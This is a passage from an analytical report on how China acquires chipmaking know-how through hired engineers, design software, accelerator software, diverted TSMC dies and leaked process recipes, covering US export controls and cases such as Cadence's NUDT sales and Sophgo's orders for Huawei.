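Many people in the industry believe hiring is the most powerful way to acquire know-how. Business Next credits Liang with pushing Samsung past TSMC "near single-handedly" and concludes that people matter more than EUV machines. Taiwan's history gives this view some support. AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor, said in a documentary quoted by SemiWiki that nearly everyone who built Taiwan's chip industry had ties to Silicon Valley and brought know-how home.

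But people remember the moves that worked, so an estimate based only on Liang and the founders of MetaX would make hiring look more effective than it is. Chiang Shang-yi, who headed research at TSMC while Liang was there, later ran HSMC, a new foundry in Wuhan that collapsed before it made any chips. Bitmain allegedly recruited hundreds of engineers but is still known mainly for mining cryptocurrency.

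Liang's career allows a better comparison because he joined two companies that were trying to catch TSMC. Samsung briefly overtook TSMC about five years after he arrived in South Korea, but SMIC has not done so in the nine years since he joined. In June 2026 Low and colleagues still put China's most advanced process at 7 nm, while TSMC was producing 2 nm chips. Samsung was closer to the leader at the start and could buy any machine it wanted, whereas SMIC could not get EUV machines. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that what an engineer can achieve depends heavily on the new employer's equipment.

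How much know-how an engineer can transfer also depends on colleagues. Liang took five people with him, Chen Weiliang brought much of MetaX's management from AMD, and the Shenzhen prototype needed a team of ASML veterans. An analyst who hears about a senior hire should therefore find out who else moved and whether they had worked together. Even a strong team may fail without the right suppliers and enough time. Nikon and Canon had made lithography machines for decades and faced no export ban, yet neither brought an EUV machine to market.

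Hired experts also train the people around them, so their influence can continue after a ban on further hiring. The graduates in Shenzhen who learn to rebuild an ASML component will keep that skill even if no more ASML engineers arrive.

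## Access to design tools, licensed designs and software

A chip architect who changes employer still needs software to turn a design into a form that a foundry can manufacture. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (part of the German group Siemens) sell most of this software. These or other companies also license ready-made designs for parts of a chip. Most Chinese companies can legally buy the software and license the designs. Users of the finished chip need other software to run AI models on it, and much of that is free.

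### From hardware code to layout

EDA software turns the engineers' hardware code into a layout file, which the foundry uses to make masks, the stencils for printing each layer. The table shows the main steps. The market shares are for chips at 7 nm and below and come from *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026).

| Step | What the software does | What it needs from the foundry | Leading products' share |
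|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Tests the hardware code | Little or nothing | Synopsys 45–50%, Cadence 40–45% |
| Emulation | Runs the whole design on special hardware | Little or nothing | Cadence 55–60%, Synopsys 35–40% |
| Synthesis | Translates the code into a network of standard cells | The speed, power and size of each cell | Synopsys 84–85% |
| Place and route | Positions the cells and draws the wires | Cell shapes and wiring rules | Split between Synopsys and Cadence |
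| Timing signoff | Checks that every signal arrives on time | Models of cell and wire delays | Synopsys over 90% |
| Physical verification | Checks the layout against the foundry's rules and the circuit list | The rules, in a form the tool can read | Siemens over 85% |

The information in the third column comes in the foundry's PDK. Timing shows why the tools are of little use without it. A signal has to get from one storage element to the next within a clock cycle, so

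T ≥ c + w + m

where T is the length of the cycle, c the delay through the cells on the path, w the delay along the wires and m a safety margin. At 2 gigahertz the cycle lasts 500 picoseconds. Suppose the PDK gives 330 for the cells and 120 for the wires, and the designers allow a margin of 30. The path takes 480 picoseconds and passes. If the foundry's wires are really 25 percent slower, it takes 510 and the chip fails at that speed. The software does its sums correctly in both cases, but only the foundry can supply the right numbers.

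Design rules and timing checks multiply with each process generation. Kundojjala and colleagues count more than 25,000 design rules at 3 nm. Engineers must also check timing at 20 to 30 or more combinations of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation, compared with five to seven at 28 nm. Foundries begin developing a process design kit (PDK) with the toolmakers about two years before production, and tell customers which products to use for the final checks. A new toolmaker therefore needs a foundry's cooperation as well as good programmers. SMIC has been on the US Entity List since December 2020, so American companies need a licence to supply it with controlled technology, including help with developing a PDK.

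A layout error that reaches the foundry costs $50 million to $100 million to correct on a leading process and delays the product by six to twelve months. Companies spend about 65 percent of design time checking that the design works, using simulation, emulation and other methods. A follower with poor design tools could still produce a layout, but it would probably find more of its mistakes only after the chip was made.

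### Know-how for sale

Few companies design every part of an accelerator from scratch. Synopsys licenses standard-cell libraries, on-chip memories, security circuits, and the interfaces that connect a chip to its memory and to other devices (Synopsys, 2026). Kundojjala and colleagues put Synopsys's revenue from licensed designs at $1.7 billion and Cadence's at over $700 million. The British company Arm licenses processor cores. Under one of its programmes, customers can evaluate the whole catalogue for an annual fee and pay royalties only on chips that go into production.

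A customer who licenses a chip design is largely paying for debugging that the supplier has already done. The interface to an HBM stack, for example, has to pass data over thousands of fine wires without errors, and engineers can't be sure it works until they have measured it in silicon. The supplier has often already tested it on a particular foundry process. The interface usually comes as a finished layout, so a version proven at TSMC does not help a company that manufactures at SMIC. Processor cores often come as hardware code and are easier to move to another foundry.

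A company can license a working processor design without learning how to design the next one. In 2016 AMD licensed processor technology to a Chinese joint venture, and the Chinese company Hygon later sold server processors closely based on AMD's Zen design. After the United States added Hygon to the Entity List in 2019, Hygon could no longer rely on AMD for newer designs, but it kept the technology it already had and developed its own successors. These were general-purpose processors, not accelerators, but a company that licensed an accelerator design would face the same question of whether it could develop later designs without the licensor.

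Licensing also makes theft harder to detect. Two competing chips may contain the same memory interface because both companies licensed it from Synopsys. Licensed hardware code can also include the supplier's signal names. Finding a rival's internal names in a chip is strong evidence of copying only after an investigator has ruled out a common supplier.

### The 2022 rule on new transistors

US controls on design software have been much narrower than those on chipmaking machines. In August 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors. The gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on all sides in these transistors but covers only three sides in a FinFET. BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) describes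 gate-all-around transistors as key to reaching 3 nm and below. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that does not include China, had agreed on the restriction in December 2021.

The rule covers tools specially designed to take such a chip from code to layout or to optimise its power or timing, whether or not the exporter includes a PDK. Toolmakers sell software in modules, and the same module often works for several kinds of transistor, so it is hard to tell which modules are "specially designed" for the new kind. BIS acknowledged the difficulty and asked the industry which features mattered.

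The rule has had little to restrict so far, because SMIC's most advanced processes use FinFETs. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin does too. Nvidia is due to move to gate-all-around transistors with its Feynman generation, which Epoch AI expects in 2028. The restriction could matter more when a Chinese foundry is ready to make such transistors, because its customers would then need tools that American companies may not sell them without a licence.

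### The halt of 2025

On 23 May 2025 BIS imposed much broader licence requirements for China in letters to Cadence and Siemens (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). Synopsys (2025) received its letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial forecasts the same day. According to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn (2025)), the letters to Siemens covered the export categories for ordinary design software and technology. The licence requirements no longer depended on the age of the process or the type of transistor.

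China could respond by holding up Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys, an American maker of simulation software, which needed Chinese approval. Regulators delayed their decision, according to Wang's *China delays Synopsys–Ansys deal amid heightened US tech export curbs*. On 2 July BIS withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect, according to Synopsys, and the purchase closed later that month. Washington and Beijing were negotiating over trade throughout, so the restrictions look more like a bargaining move than a settled plan to hold back Chinese chip design.

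The 40-day halt was also too short to test what such a plan would do. Synopsys's contracts in China usually run for two to three and a half years, with a new licence key each year, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025). If renewals are spread evenly, about 11 percent of customers would have needed a new key during the halt. The rest could keep working, though they lost access to much of the support material, and Synopsys could not take on new customers. By mid-June, Synopsys had resumed selling some hardware and licensed designs.

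### Cadence and the military university

Less than four weeks after the halt ended, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. The customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, or NUDT, which answers to the country's top military body. The United States had put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American parts in supercomputers thought to support nuclear weapons simulation.

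Cadence's export control officer told staff about NUDT's listing on the day it happened. Sales to NUDT continued under an alias, Central South CAD Center. According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the head of sales in China told colleagues that May to write the alias in English and NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary installed hardware on NUDT's campus, and NUDT staff downloaded software and licensed designs from Cadence's website.

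BIS (2025) valued these exports at $45.3 million. When Cadence stopped selling to the alias in 2020, it agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip company. Cadence knew or had reason to know that Phytium was closely linked to the university. The combined penalties exceeded $140 million, about three times the value of the exports.

The case shows that NUDT obtained Cadence's design tools, but the government's announcements do not name a chip that the university designed with them. NUDT was designing accelerators during those years. After the United States blocked it from buying more of Intel's accelerators in 2015, it developed its own, the Matrix-2000, and had installed it in the Tianhe-2 supercomputer by 2018. If NUDT used Cadence's products to design that chip, American tools helped it get around the ban.

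### The position in late 2026

Most Chinese designers can again buy American tools for FinFET chips, but companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, need a licence. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended that rule in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as giving the truce between the two governments more time.

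BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, tightens the limits on foundries, but none of the four main changes that Morrison Foerster lists in it restricts sales of design software. A Chinese company can therefore license the tools, finish a layout and still have no foundry abroad to manufacture the chip.

Makers of chip design tools want to sell more to China. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys announced that it would develop an AI model for chip design with OpenAI. Its chief product officer, Ravi Subramanian, has since said that Synopsys is exploring similar tools for the Chinese market with Chinese AI labs, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026). He also said that companies now need to finish a chip design in under a year. If such tools make that possible, a customer cut off from new versions will fall behind faster than before.

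### What an old copy is worth

TrendForce cites a Chinese report that customers could keep using Synopsys's tools after their contracts ended, but would have to maintain them themselves. Kundojjala and colleagues write that under the industry's usual licences, a customer who stops paying loses all access. The Chinese report may refer to older, permanent licences. If it doesn't, customers would have to bypass the licence check to keep using the tools. A company that has already downloaded a licensed design, however, can keep using it.

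An old design tool still works well for an old manufacturing process. When the foundry introduces a new process, the tool may not handle the new rules, and the toolmaker will not help adapt it. A newer memory standard also causes trouble because the chip company cannot download an interface design for it.

Huawei has faced these restrictions longest, since it was added to the US Entity List in May 2019. It has since released the 910B, the 910C and the 950. It has not disclosed all the tools it used, which could include old American software, Chinese products and programs written in-house. SMIC's slow progress may have made the problem easier. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use the same SMIC process for the 950 and the 960, and the next process to be only about 20 percent denser, so tools that work for one chip should also work for the next. Nvidia would be hurt more by losing updates to its tools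 because it moves to a new TSMC process every few years.

### Chinese toolmakers

In March 2023 Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that the company and its Chinese partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nm and above. Huawei was already designing accelerators for a 7 nm-class process, which was more advanced than the announced tools covered.

The largest Chinese maker of chip-design tools is Empyrean, based in Beijing. Inmapz's company profile, *Empyrean Technology*, lists "complete solutions" for analogue, memory, radio and display chips, but only "digital SoC design solutions" for digital chips. The difference in wording matters because an accelerator is mostly digital logic. TrendForce reported that in 2025 Empyrean took part in an investment in S2C, a Chinese maker of emulation and prototyping systems, to fill gaps in its own digital tools. Emulation is a sensible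 place to start, since it takes up much of a design team's time and requires little from the foundry. Empyrean also tried to buy Xpeedic, another Chinese toolmaker, but talks broke down.

Estimates of market share are rough. Empyrean's share of the Chinese market doubled from about 7 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, according to figures that SemiWiki credits to the Financial Times. TrendForce says only that Chinese toolmakers together supplied more than 10 percent of the country's needs in 2024. It puts the combined worldwide share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens at 74 percent, while Kundojjala and colleagues put the share of those three plus Ansys at over 85 percent. These figures don't measure how often Chinese tools handle the hardest steps in designing an advanced digital chip. A company that adds to Empyrean's market share by buying its analogue software could still depend on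 Synopsys for synthesis and timing.

### CUDA and CANN

An accelerator runs kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, its software for writing and running kernels, and Huawei followed with CANN in 2018. Both include compilers, libraries of tuned kernels, and software that moves data between chips. CUDA has far more users, and the most demanding are AI companies, whose work exposes faults and bottlenecks that Nvidia then fixes in software or in its next chip.

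Epoch AI notes that on identical hardware, the choice of software for serving a model can change performance more than tenfold. Better software is one of the few ways Huawei can improve performance without a better foundry. If a 950DT ran a model at 15 percent of its peak speed, doubling that to 30 percent would add as much speed as a second chip.

Better software can bring a chip closer to its peak speed but cannot raise that peak. Nvidia's B300 has a peak of 13.5 petaflops in FP4, so at 30 percent utilization it delivers about 4 petaflops. Huawei's Ascend 950DT could deliver no more than 2 petaflops, even with perfect software.

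Programmers rarely write CUDA kernels themselves. Most describe their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Meta, and PyTorch calls the right kernels for the chip. Huawei supplies an adapter that sends those calls to CANN instead. Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI, lets programmers write new kernels in a form of Python that a compiler translates for different chips. vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, runs trained models for many users at once and has a plug-in for Huawei's Ascend chips.

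Porting tools make it much easier to move an ordinary model from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. They help less with the newest models, whose developers write special kernels to get the most out of particular hardware. A kernel written in Triton may run correctly on an Ascend chip and still be slow, because its author chose block sizes to suit Nvidia's memory. Somebody who knows the Ascend then has to tune it again.

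### SIMT in the Ascend 950

Some of the difficulty in moving kernels came from the chips. CUDA uses an execution model called single instruction, multiple threads (SIMT). The programmer writes instructions for one thread, which handles a small piece of the data, and launches thousands of copies. Nvidia's hardware runs the threads in groups of 32 that normally carry out the same instruction together. Each thread can read from its own address, and when some threads take a different branch of the program, the others wait.

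The vector units in Huawei's earlier Ascend chips used SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which a program loads a block of numbers and applies one operation to all of them. This is efficient for orderly data, but the code becomes awkward when the numbers are scattered through memory or need different operations. Moving a CUDA kernel to such a chip could mean reorganising the kernel from scratch.

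Huawei announced in September 2025 that the Ascend 950 would support both models. It also reduced the smallest block the chip can fetch from memory from 512 bytes to 128. When a program needs 128 bytes from each of many scattered places, the older design fetches four times as much data as the program uses. Language models read memory this way when they look up words or send them to different parts of the model.

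SIMT support does not let the 950 run compiled CUDA programs, so programmers still have to translate the code, replace calls to Nvidia's closed libraries, and retune anything written for Nvidia's matrix units. They can keep the way they divided the work among threads, and with it much of what they learned on Nvidia's chips. The idea of SIMT was never secret, since Nvidia has explained it in its public manuals for years.

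### DeepSeek's failed training run

In the best-known test of Huawei's software, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers. According to Epoch AI, they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In August 2025, the Financial Times blamed the failure on unstable chips, slow links between them and weak software, so Huawei's CANN software was probably not the only cause.

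In May 2025 Huawei's researchers reported training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascends, at 30 percent of the chips' peak speed, so DeepSeek's failure does not mean that Ascends cannot train large models. But Huawei's researchers had chosen their model's structure to suit the hardware, while DeepSeek had its own design and years of experience with Nvidia. An outside customer's success would be better evidence that CANN, Huawei's software for Ascends, is ready for general use.

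DeepSeek has kept working with Huawei since then. When it released an experimental model in September 2025, software for running it on Ascend was available the same day. DeepSeek also published versions of its new kernels in TileLang, an open-source language that is less closely tied to Nvidia than CUDA. DeepSeek's reported order for 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips is a far larger commitment. Huawei markets the chip for both training and generating answers, and it is unclear from the order alone which use DeepSeek plans. Running a finished model is easier than training one, because users can be moved to another server if one fails, while a fault during training can stop thousands of chips at once.

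### Does denial slow rivals or finance them?

One argument for withholding tools is that a company without them makes more mistakes and takes longer. Yahoo Finance's *Synopsys forecasts muted quarter on China export restrictions, shares fall* reports that restrictions had kept Synopsys's Chinese customers from starting new designs. This may not support the argument, because the story dates from early 2026, months after the halt on tools ended. The customers may have held back because they could not get advanced chips manufactured, or because they were on the Entity List.

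Opponents reply that a ban gives Chinese toolmakers customers they could not have won otherwise. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports on a study that makes this case for US controls more generally. If Chinese toolmakers have 10 to 14 percent of their home market, a complete and lasting ban would open up a market seven to ten times their present sales. Cadence alone earned 18 percent of its revenue in China in the quarter after the halt, according to MarketBeat. That share of its average quarterly revenue in 2025 is about $240 million, more than Empyrean's sales for all of 2024 (about 1.2 billion yuan, or $170 million).

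The 2025 halt produced no such windfall. Empyrean's revenue grew by 21 percent in 2024, 13 percent in the first half of 2025 and under 10 percent in the first quarter of 2026, when it lost 73 million yuan, according to Quartr's *Empyrean Technology (301269) H2 2025 earnings summary*. China's share of Cadence's revenue doubled from 9 percent as soon as sales resumed. Customers went back to the American product when they could, although some of the increase was probably delayed business and some customers may have been stocking up in case of another ban.

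A halt of a few weeks in design-tool sales can't settle the argument over restricting them, because designing an advanced chip takes one to two years and few teams would change tools partway through. A longer ban would probably hurt most Chinese designers for several years, but also send more money toward improving Chinese tools. It would affect Huawei less, since the company has already gone more than seven years without normal access and is now limited mainly by memory and manufacturing.

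The argument that denial builds up a rival is stronger for accelerator software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long used it to argue for selling chips to China. When Chinese labs cannot get Nvidia's chips, they move work to Huawei's Ascend chips, find their faults and give Huawei the kind of feedback that improved Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI thinks this could make CANN, Huawei's equivalent software, competitive, and that Chinese labs may share more with Huawei than closed Western labs would with a chipmaker. A programmer can also improve a kernel in days, without waiting for a foundry to prepare a process design kit (PDK). But Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA, and Chinese labs choose Nvidia when they can get it. Selling them H200s should slow Huawei's software by keeping more of their work on CUDA, but it also gives them more computing power immediately.

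## Foundries that manufacture for a concealed customer

When the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei lost the factory that made its accelerators but kept engineers who knew how to design chips for it. A company in that position can still get the foundry's chips through another company that orders them under its own name. The concealed customer receives better dies than anyone in its own country could make, but it learns little about how to make them, and the supply stops when someone discovers the arrangement.

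### What a foundry knows about an order

A foundry gets a customer's design as a layout file, and it also knows who is paying, how many wafers they want and how large the die is. Given this information, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in* is a little too generous to TSMC when it argues that the company cannot tell at any point who developed a chip or where it will end up.

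A chip's performance is harder for a foundry to judge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that the file may not make the chip's speed clear. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product. A die whose performance seems modest on its own can end up in a package that exceeds the US limits.

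The customer learns just as little about the foundry. It gets a PDK, working dies and some test results. The recipes, machine settings and methods for tracking down defects stay inside the foundry unless somebody leaks them.

### Sophgo's orders

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining chips. TSMC made dies for Sophgo on a 7 nm-class process in 2023 and 2024. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China (2026) says Sophgo ordered the dies as if they were for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

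In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC-made die. It matched the one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and the Commerce Department investigated. In January 2025 the department added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List, 14 of the 16 under China and two under Singapore. One reason it gave was the "risk of diversion to Huawei", as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*.

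TSMC dies continued to appear in Huawei's chips after the shipments stopped. In October 2025, TechInsights reported finding them in several samples of the newer 910C, along with an older type of HBM, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The samples also contained Samsung and SK Hynix parts. This is strong evidence about those samples, but it doesn't show what share of all 910Cs had foreign dies. It also doesn't show that TSMC was still supplying Huawei in 2025, because Huawei could have been using dies it already had.

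Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly 3 million dies matching Sophgo's design and that most of them likely ended up with Huawei. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which the House committee cites, valued the wafers at roughly $500 million. Together, these outside estimates imply about $170 a die, or less than $350 for the two dies in a 910C. DeepSeek is reportedly paying $16,000 for each of Huawei's newer 950DTs, so the price of the wafers is a poor guide to their value to Huawei.

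### From dies to accelerators

Each 910C needs two compute dies, and some packages fail during assembly. The number of finished accelerators is therefore

N = D × y / 2

where D is the number of working dies and y the share of packages that survive. Taking "nearly 3 million" as 2.9 million, Huawei could have made 1.45 million 910Cs with no losses, and about 1.09 million if one package in four failed. Tom's Hardware puts the figure at around a million.

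Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends of all types in 2025. If all of them had been 910Cs and a quarter of the packages had failed, making them would have taken 2.1 million dies. The dies ordered through Sophgo could have more than covered the year's output. Huawei had already put some of them into 910Bs, which have one compute die each, and SMIC was also making Ascend dies. Even so, Huawei's 2025 output is clearly a poor guide to what SMIC could make.

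The 1.09 million accelerators would have the computing power of about 830,000 H100s, counting each 910C as 0.76 of an H100. That is nearly as much as Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026, and Nvidia makes that much in about two weeks at its 2026 rate.

### The memory stockpile

The dies could not be used without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each 910C has 128 gigabytes of it, in eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. China had hardly begun to produce HBM, so Huawei needed foreign stacks, and the US did not restrict their sale to China until December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before then. Before packaging losses, 10 million stacks would be enough for 1.25 million 910Cs, and a higher estimate of about 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million.

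Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that what was left at the start of the year, plus stacks smuggled in during 2025, will go into a final batch of about 430,000 910Cs. Most of the leftover memory is an older Samsung type that does not fit the 950DT, which partly explains why Huawei is still making the 910C.

If all 800,000 Ascends of 2025 were 910Cs, the two years together would require 2.46 million dies even if every package worked. TSMC's 2.9 million dies would be enough only if Huawei lost no more than 15 percent of packages and had used none of the dies in 910Bs, so SMIC probably supplied a good part of the total.

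A company doesn't learn how to stack memory by buying it, just as it doesn't learn lithography by buying dies. Once its memory stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese memory makers. Epoch AI thinks those makers will supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 accelerators in 2026.

### The investigation of TSMC

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. Commerce Department rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, which would be $1 billion based on SemiAnalysis's figure of $500 million. The reported sum therefore looks more like the legal maximum than a forecast.

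Fines in two other Huawei cases were smaller relative to the sales. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over $1.1 billion worth of hard drives it had sent to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. Bosch's penalty was half the value of its sales, according to Morales (2026), *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*. At those ratios, the fine on $500 million would be about $140 million or $250 million. Cadence paid three times the value of its exports, but it pleaded guilty to a crime and its staff had hidden the customer's name.

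The department usually begins by sending a company a proposed charging letter, which lists the violations and explains how it calculated the fine. The company then has 30 days to respond. The department had taken no official step against TSMC when Reuters reported on the case, and in August 2026 the House Select Committee on China still described the $1 billion penalty as "potential". No settlement has been announced.

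TSMC has said that it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. In its annual report, it added that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits our visibility" into who uses the final products, and that it could not fully ensure that nobody would divert its chips. That is true of any foundry. But Sophgo's order looked odd, because a little-known affiliate of a cryptocurrency-mining company was ordering a die that had tens of billions of transistors and must have been very expensive to develop. TSMC may not have been able to recognise Huawei's work from the layout, but it could have asked who would buy millions of these dies from Sophgo.

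### What foundries now have to check

Before 2025, foundries mostly had to look for warning signs. One sign, added in October 2023, was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, so this sign missed some restricted chips.

The rule that BIS issued in January 2025 shifted the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip, which needs a US licence wherever in the world it is going. The original rule gave foundries three ways around the presumption:

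- The designer is on a US list of approved companies, or counts as "authorised". The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, and none from mainland China. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, has no Chinese parent, and agrees to let the foundry report on its orders.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors or no HBM. This is a simplified version of the test that the law firm WSGR describes.
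- An approved packaging company outside China vouches for the transistor count of the finished product.

These tests rely on facts a foundry can check. It knows which process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packager. A customer's claim about speed is much harder to verify.

For authorised designers, the foundry reports the products and quantities sold to BIS every quarter and fills in a vetting form. The form asks whether the designer is a genuine business, whether anyone in the deal is on a US screening list, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. If the foundry can't explain a suspicious answer, it must treat it as a warning sign and investigate before going ahead. Authorised status was meant to be a stopgap while companies applied for approval. The deadline to apply was April 2026, but Bureau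 of Industry and Security (2026) moved it to the end of December.

For a while it was unclear whether the foundry rule applied in full, because its worldwide licence requirement came from a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The House committee believed TSMC and other foundries were still following the foundry rule, but worried that one might stop, and asked BIS to settle the matter. In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It kept the foundry presumption and, according to Morrison Foerster, left fewer ways to avoid it for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

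Before the change, TSMC could check a Chinese customer's design against the US limits and make the chip if it fell below them. It has now halted affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a US licence, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Those customers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips without HBM or advanced packaging. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If the source is right, Chinese accelerator companies still had access to a much better foundry than SMIC two years after the Sophgo discovery.

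TSMC's staff must also look more closely at where customers operate, who owns them, who packages their chips and which routes the shipments take. The checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in places such as Japan, Europe and the United States, which matters because a front company can be based outside China. In early 2025 TSMC dropped PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, after an internal investigation raised concerns about possible export violations.

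The new checks should make another order on Sophgo's scale much harder to hide, but a smaller order from a company with real products and well-concealed owners could still get through. The November rule also gives Chinese designers more reason to try placing hidden orders, because some of them have just lost a legal way to get the same chips. Those that don't try will probably turn to SMIC, where they will compete with Huawei for capacity.

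### What Huawei gained besides chips

Huawei's clearest gain was time. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 80 dies the size of those in the 910C. At the 90 percent yield that Blablová and Rahman cite for TSMC, making 2.9 million working dies takes about 40,000 wafers. At 50 percent, the most their figures allow for SMIC, it takes more than 72,000. If SMIC could have spared 5,000 wafers a month, an illustrative figure, it would have needed over 14 months.

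TSMC's dies also let Huawei start building a customer base while US controls were keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China. A company that buys Ascends has to train its programmers on CANN and adapt its models, which gives it a reason to buy the next Ascend. Customers also found faults in CANN for Huawei to fix, and those fixes can carry over to the 950 even though SMIC is expected to make most of its dies.

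Huawei gained experience with large systems in the same way. A million 910Cs would fill about 2,600 of its 384-chip CloudMatrix systems. Engineers can simulate a network of that size, but they learn by operating real machines which optical links fail and how to keep a job running when a chip dies. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive with Nvidia in large systems and networking, and chips made in Taiwan probably helped Huawei reach that position.

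The gain in manufacturing knowledge was much smaller. Huawei could compare TSMC's dies with SMIC's, which would help its engineers tell design mistakes from faults in SMIC's process. But SMIC may have learned less than it otherwise would have, because each accelerator die that came from TSMC was one fewer for SMIC to practise on.

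## Leaks of chipmaking processes

A leak of TSMC's process would be more useful to SMIC than the dies TSMC made for Huawei, because SMIC has a factory where it could try the process. Courts in Taiwan and South Korea ruled on several such leaks in 2026, so the evidence for this channel is better than for most others.

| Source of the secrets | Material | Intended recipient | Did it arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
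| TSMC, early 2000s | Process documents | SMIC | Yes, according to a US jury |
| Samsung, 2016 | Notes and photographs of an 18 nm memory recipe | CXMT, a Chinese memory maker | Yes, according to a South Korean court |
| TSMC, 2023–2024 | 21 documents on processes and materials | A planned company in China | No, according to prosecutors |
| TSMC, 2023–2025 | Photographs of files on the 2 nm process | Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary | Yes, at least to an employee |

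### What a process recipe contains

A process recipe lists, in order, every step in making a chip. For each step it gives the machine, the materials, settings such as temperature and pressure, and the measurements a wafer must pass before it moves on. Samsung's recipe for 18 nm DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, has roughly 600 steps, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026).

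The steps in a chipmaking process depend on one another. If a company copies the etching time for a hole but deposits a slightly thicker film, the hole does not go all the way through and the circuit fails. A company that steals 500 of the 600 steps is therefore less than five-sixths of the way to a working process, because its engineers may have to change the stolen steps to fit the ones they develop themselves. They also have to adapt the settings to their own machines and find another method for any step that needs a machine they cannot buy.

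Even with a complete recipe, most large chips will fail at first. Suppose a foundry gets 70 percent of its dies to work when each measures 137 square millimetres, about the size of a phone processor. In the simple yield formula Y = e^(−A × D), the number of fatal defects per square centimetre is then

D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 = 0.26

At the same defect density, 35 percent of dies work if they measure 400 square millimetres, like those in Huawei's 950, but only 12 percent work if they measure 800 square millimetres, like those in Nvidia's B300. To get 70 percent of the larger dies to work, the foundry has to cut the defect density to 0.045 defects per square centimetre, about a sixth of its starting value.

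Defects become harder to trace as they become rarer, because engineers have to process more wafers to find the step at fault. If 600 steps contributed equally, each would cause one fatal defect in about every three wafers at the higher density and one in every nineteen at the lower. If engineers halved the defect density every year, an illustrative rate, getting from the higher density to the lower would take two and a half years. Spare cores and spare rows of memory make real yields higher than the formula's estimates.

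A follower with a leaked recipe does not need to work out the sequence of steps. The leader's records of past defects and their causes would probably help more with the next task, raising yield.

### Samsung's recipe at CXMT

The fullest evidence on how much a leaked process helps a chipmaker comes from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. HBM is built from DRAM, so CXMT's progress matters directly to Huawei. Epoch AI thinks CXMT may also supply the slower memory in Huawei's 950PR.

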